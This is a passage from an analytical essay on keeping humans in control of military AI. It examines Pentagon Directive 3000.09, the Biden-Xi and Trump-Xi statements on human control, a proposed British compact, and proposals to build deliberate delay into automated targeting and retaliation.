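These wars barely test the last and most alarming step in the argument for machine speed, in which each side's systems respond to the other's before anyone can reconsider. Maven, Gospel and Lavender advised people, who could refuse or wait. Automation was also uneven. Hamas had nothing comparable, and Iran reportedly relied on satellite pictures of American bases that MizarVision, a Shanghai company, had labelled with AI and posted online. In Ukraine both armies use huge numbers of drones, but only one of the armies belongs to a great power, and people still choose most of the targets.

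In their exchange of attacks in late June, the United States and Iran had a day or two between moves in which to talk. A drone hit a merchant ship on 25 June, and Washington blamed Iran. American aircraft struck on 26 June, and Iran fired missiles at American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain on 28 June. By 29 June the two governments had agreed to stop, as D'Urso reported in *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* (2026). If both forces had responded automatically, all three attacks could have happened before a diplomat had read the first report.

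## Official rules and agreements on human control

If political control reasserts itself as war speeds up, governments can be expected to make rules that keep people in charge, and to follow them even when acting faster would give an advantage. Governments have made several such rules, but a rule can require a person to take part in a decision without giving that person enough time to think or enough information to question the machine's output. An officer could meet that requirement by approving a strike in 20 seconds, or by approving it after an hour spent reading a summary that the targeting software wrote.

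### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, still treats it as the American standard. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

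The directive's rule is mainly about design. A weapon can satisfy it even if nobody approves individual shots, because the directive permits autonomous weapons and explains how officials may approve them. When the revision came out, an official quoted by Breaking Defense said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. Others in the debate prefer "meaningful" or "effective" human control, as Just Security notes, though those words need defining too.

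There is a reasonable case for vagueness. A rule that gave an operator at least thirty seconds per target would make a ship's missile defences useless, and thirty seconds might still be too short for a drone hunting vehicles in a town. But a vague rule leaves someone to decide what is appropriate for each weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must do so again before the forces receive them. The officials limit what can be delegated in advance by checking, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for further input.

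The directive also requires that operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. Designers must use data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. These requirements do not guarantee that the operator sees the evidence about a particular target before the weapon fires.

The directive's nearest thing to a time requirement is in its glossary. A weapon counts as "operator-supervised" only if its design lets the operator step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a weapon fires every two seconds and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and stop it, the weapon will have fired about five times by then. That may be acceptable when the targets are rockets over open sea, but not when they are aircraft near a civilian airport. Tying the time limit to the damage makes more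 sense than setting a fixed number of seconds, but this definition covers only supervised weapons, and the directive also allows unsupervised ones.

### Where the directive stops

Some supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include those that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, when the incoming attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. The exemption makes sense for intercepting missiles, where a late decision is useless, but it means the department examines a weapon's autonomy less closely in the cases where its operator has the least time.

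In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for other weapons too. This removes the check by senior officials that a weapon meets the requirement for human judgment, though the requirement itself still applies. A government is most likely to claim urgent need during a war or just before one.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons. It would therefore not cover the kind of automatic counterattack people feared from MonsterMind, even though decision compression is most severe in cyber operations. It also excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven recommends targets but has no weapons of its own, so the directive seems to impose few requirements on it unless the department counts it as part of a weapon system. Yet the disputes over Minab and Gaza were about software that advises people. In September 2026, critics told a hearing in Washington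 that AI may supply targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved to make the standard harder to change by putting the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft also covers other military AI and would have commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Such a law would bind later defence secretaries but leave "appropriate" as vague as before.

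### Biden, Trump and Xi

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI.

The Lima promise rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons without anyone's approval. It would have permitted the Soviet Dead Hand, because that system left the launch to an officer in a bunker. It would also permit a president to decide in six minutes based on a warning that software produced and nobody checked. Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning on his screen before any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Lima wording doesn't cover that stage. The two leaders set up no way to check each other's compliance.

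The next administration agreed to something broader and less definite. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described their agreement on the television channel CNBC, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He put it in different ways:

- People should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
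- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

Bessent's versions set different rules. Read literally, the one about "any military decisions" would forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at an incoming missile, which American policy allows. The one about launching an operation requires much less, since a president who ordered a war would satisfy it no matter how his forces chose the next 13,000 targets. Bessent did not say what makes an action major, and none of his versions mentions how long the person should have to decide or what that person should know.

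No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to a Voice of America report that month. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduced the account of China's state news agency, in which Xi says that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

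Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on a principle before officials write it down. But an officer cannot follow an unwritten rule that his own government has not defined, and neither government could show that the other had broken such a rule.

The two governments put some commitments in writing after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI, with a meeting due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. These commitments to communicate might give leaders better information in a crisis, but they don't require either side to keep a person involved in any decision.

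### The British proposal

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the text his office published, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

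Burnham's concern extends beyond war to keeping people in charge of how AI develops. A country could do that without giving officers time to question a target, or give them that time while losing control of AI development. Disclosing incidents could still help with the military problem, because other governments could learn from what went wrong in a clash between automated forces.

Other states may not accept a binding agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation while in Shenzhen, the same day he held talks with Xi.

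| Rule or promise | Must a person take part? | Time to judge | Information to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, but perhaps only before the weapon is switched on | Enough to stop a supervised weapon before unacceptable damage | The weapon's status, with no guarantee about the target |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes, in any decision to use nuclear weapons | No requirement | No requirement |
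| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Yes, at least in major operations | No requirement | No requirement |
| Burnham's proposed compact | Yes, in some form of oversight | Not yet settled | Some, through disclosure and independent checks |

### Orders to go faster

The same governments have also been telling their forces to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an "AI First" strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. A few days later Pete Hegseth praised Elon Musk's method of questioning every requirement and urged his audience to "delete the dumb ones, and accelerate like hell", as quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. In June Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI, according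 to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

In November, Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the lengthy process of buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He had also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo reported on 2 December set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

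China's stated aims are similar. In his report to the Communist Party congress in 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". China has also said at United Nations talks that it favours restricting lethal autonomous weapons, but in a 2018 position paper it defined them very narrowly. A weapon would count only if it ran without human intervention from start to finish and could not be switched off. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition, even if it worked too fast for anyone to use the switch.

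An army that acquires a drone in six months instead of six years can still require an officer to approve every attack. But under Directive 3000.09, people exercise much of their judgment during design and testing, so a shorter approval process can weaken that judgment if it leaves less time for tests. A fault that appears on average once in 500 hours of use has about an 86 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 hours of testing, but only an 18 per cent chance in 100 hours.

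The demand for speed comes from Trump and Hegseth, the civilian leaders whose authority the theory of political control relies on, so it does not mean that soldiers or machines have escaped that control. The rules on human judgment also remain in force. An officer who is short of time has to work out whether his superiors care more about those rules or about speed.

### Building delay back in

Some writers want governments to deliberately restore the delays that software removes. Anisha Mohammed, an Oxford undergraduate, makes this case in *Governing Acceleration*, published in the Oxford Political Review. She argues that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss most of the problem, because advisory software already shapes decisions that people formally make. Once a system presents a strike as urgent and highly likely to succeed, an officer can look reckless for disagreeing or incompetent for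 waiting.

She proposes using friction as a form of governance. Human review would be mandatory when a conflict reached certain escalation thresholds. The riskiest decisions would carry a fixed delay, and independent teams would look for faults in the software's recommendations before anyone acted on them. She adds that this works only if armed forces treat restraint as good judgment and politicians accept the disadvantages of going slower.

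Clausewitz's friction was accidental and hindered good decisions as much as bad ones. Mohammed's version is selective, so it is closer to the suspension of action, or to the many people whose agreement a ruler once needed. It is also easier to remove than a physical obstacle such as mud, because a minister can abolish a review team.

Delay alone gives an officer no new information if she spends the extra hour with the same summary on her screen. The challenge teams address this weakness. At Minab, the database had held the wrong record for years, and another hour would have helped only if someone had used it to look at the newer images.

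Tshilidzi Marwala reaches a similar position in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*. He describes how predictions could reinforce each other. One country's AI estimates a 70 per cent chance of attack and raises that country's defences. The other country's AI interprets this as preparation for an attack and raises defences in response, which seems to confirm the first estimate. Marwala would therefore limit how fast a military model can retrain itself on new data without human review. He also wants auditable records built into the weapons, and people able to prevent automatic escalation in the most serious situations. The limit on retraining is a useful addition because it slows the formation of a false estimate as well as the response to it.

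Unlike a general pause, a limit on automatic retaliation could let a government's systems shoot down whatever was coming towards them, but forbid them to strike the place it came from until a person approved. If both sides did this, a false alarm would use up some interceptors but kill nobody on the other side. The line between defence and retaliation is not always clear, since the best defence against a missile launcher may be to destroy it before it fires again, but it is clearer than the line between major and minor operations.

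A crisis hotline lets leaders use a pause to contact the other side. Without one, a government that waits ten minutes before responding has only its own sensors to rely on. The pause is also necessary, because otherwise the call comes after the forces have responded. The Biden administration restored several channels with Beijing in the second half of its term, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Such channels help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

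The new channel for AI incidents could also run into difficulty if agencies are not prepared to use it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that if agencies cannot evaluate AI systems, agree on thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process". The official who answers the phone needs to know within minutes whether his own side's drone has malfunctioned, and needs permission to admit it. In Payne's simulated crises, no model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident. A government might also be reluctant to admit an accident, because doing so would reveal a weakness.

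### The risk of slowing down alone

An obvious objection is that a country that builds in delay may lose to an enemy that does not. Marwala concedes that even three seconds spent contacting a distant server can be critical against a hypersonic missile or a cyberattack. Governments already feel competitive pressure to delegate decisions to machines, and a rule that seems to cause the loss of lives or ships would be hard to defend in wartime.

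In Richardson's model, one state can prevent a runaway arms race by restraining itself, but it ends up with fewer arms than its rival. With the original values, each state's reaction was 0.8 and both settled at 5 units of arms. Suppose one state doubles its reaction to 1.6 and the other halves its own to 0.4. The product of the two reactions is unchanged, so the race is still stable, but the restrained state now settles at 3.9 units and its rival at 7.2. Little more than half its rival's arms may be enough for a country that only has to deter an attack, but not for one that expects to fight a battle the next day.

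If governments agreed to limit automation, they would share the disadvantages of keeping people in control. Compliance would be hard to prove, because a government can change a weapon's setting from requiring human approval to acting automatically without anyone outside noticing. It would be just as hard for a government to prove that its weapons were automatic.

Physical delays are easier to observe than software. If a country stores its nuclear warheads away from its missiles, it needs hours to bring them together, and the other side has some chance of seeing the vehicles move. This gives everyone time, regardless of what the software can do. It works less well for drones, which leave the factory ready to use, and a country will accept it only if it believes its stored weapons would survive an attack. Countries also have no common authority that can impose the pause, as an exchange can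 on its traders.

The other reply is to confine delay to the gravest decisions, where accuracy matters most relative to speed. Suppose a warning of nuclear attack is ten times as likely to be false as true, and waiting ten minutes exposes nine in ten of the false warnings. For each real attack the country answers late, the wait prevents it from launching nine attacks by mistake. Waiting is therefore the better policy unless a late answer is more than nine times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. That is hard to believe if some of the country's weapons would survive.

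For a ship under attack, the same calculation favours firing without a pause. If half the ship's missile alarms are false, pausing saves at most one interceptor for every real missile it lets through, and the ship is worth far more than an interceptor. A navy can therefore automate its close defences and still insist that ministers approve an attack on another country's command centres. The exemptions in Directive 3000.09 roughly follow this logic for fast defences. The directive's guarantees of human control over slower decisions are much weaker, and the Lima statement protects human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

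A rule based on the seriousness of each attack can still fail if a war grows by small steps. Two automated fleets might exchange a hundred minor attacks that together start a major war, though none is serious enough to trigger a review. The threshold would have to be based on total damage, or the number of exchanges within an hour, as well as the size of the next strike. Ministers would need to set those limits in advance, and an enemy who discovered them could stay just below them.
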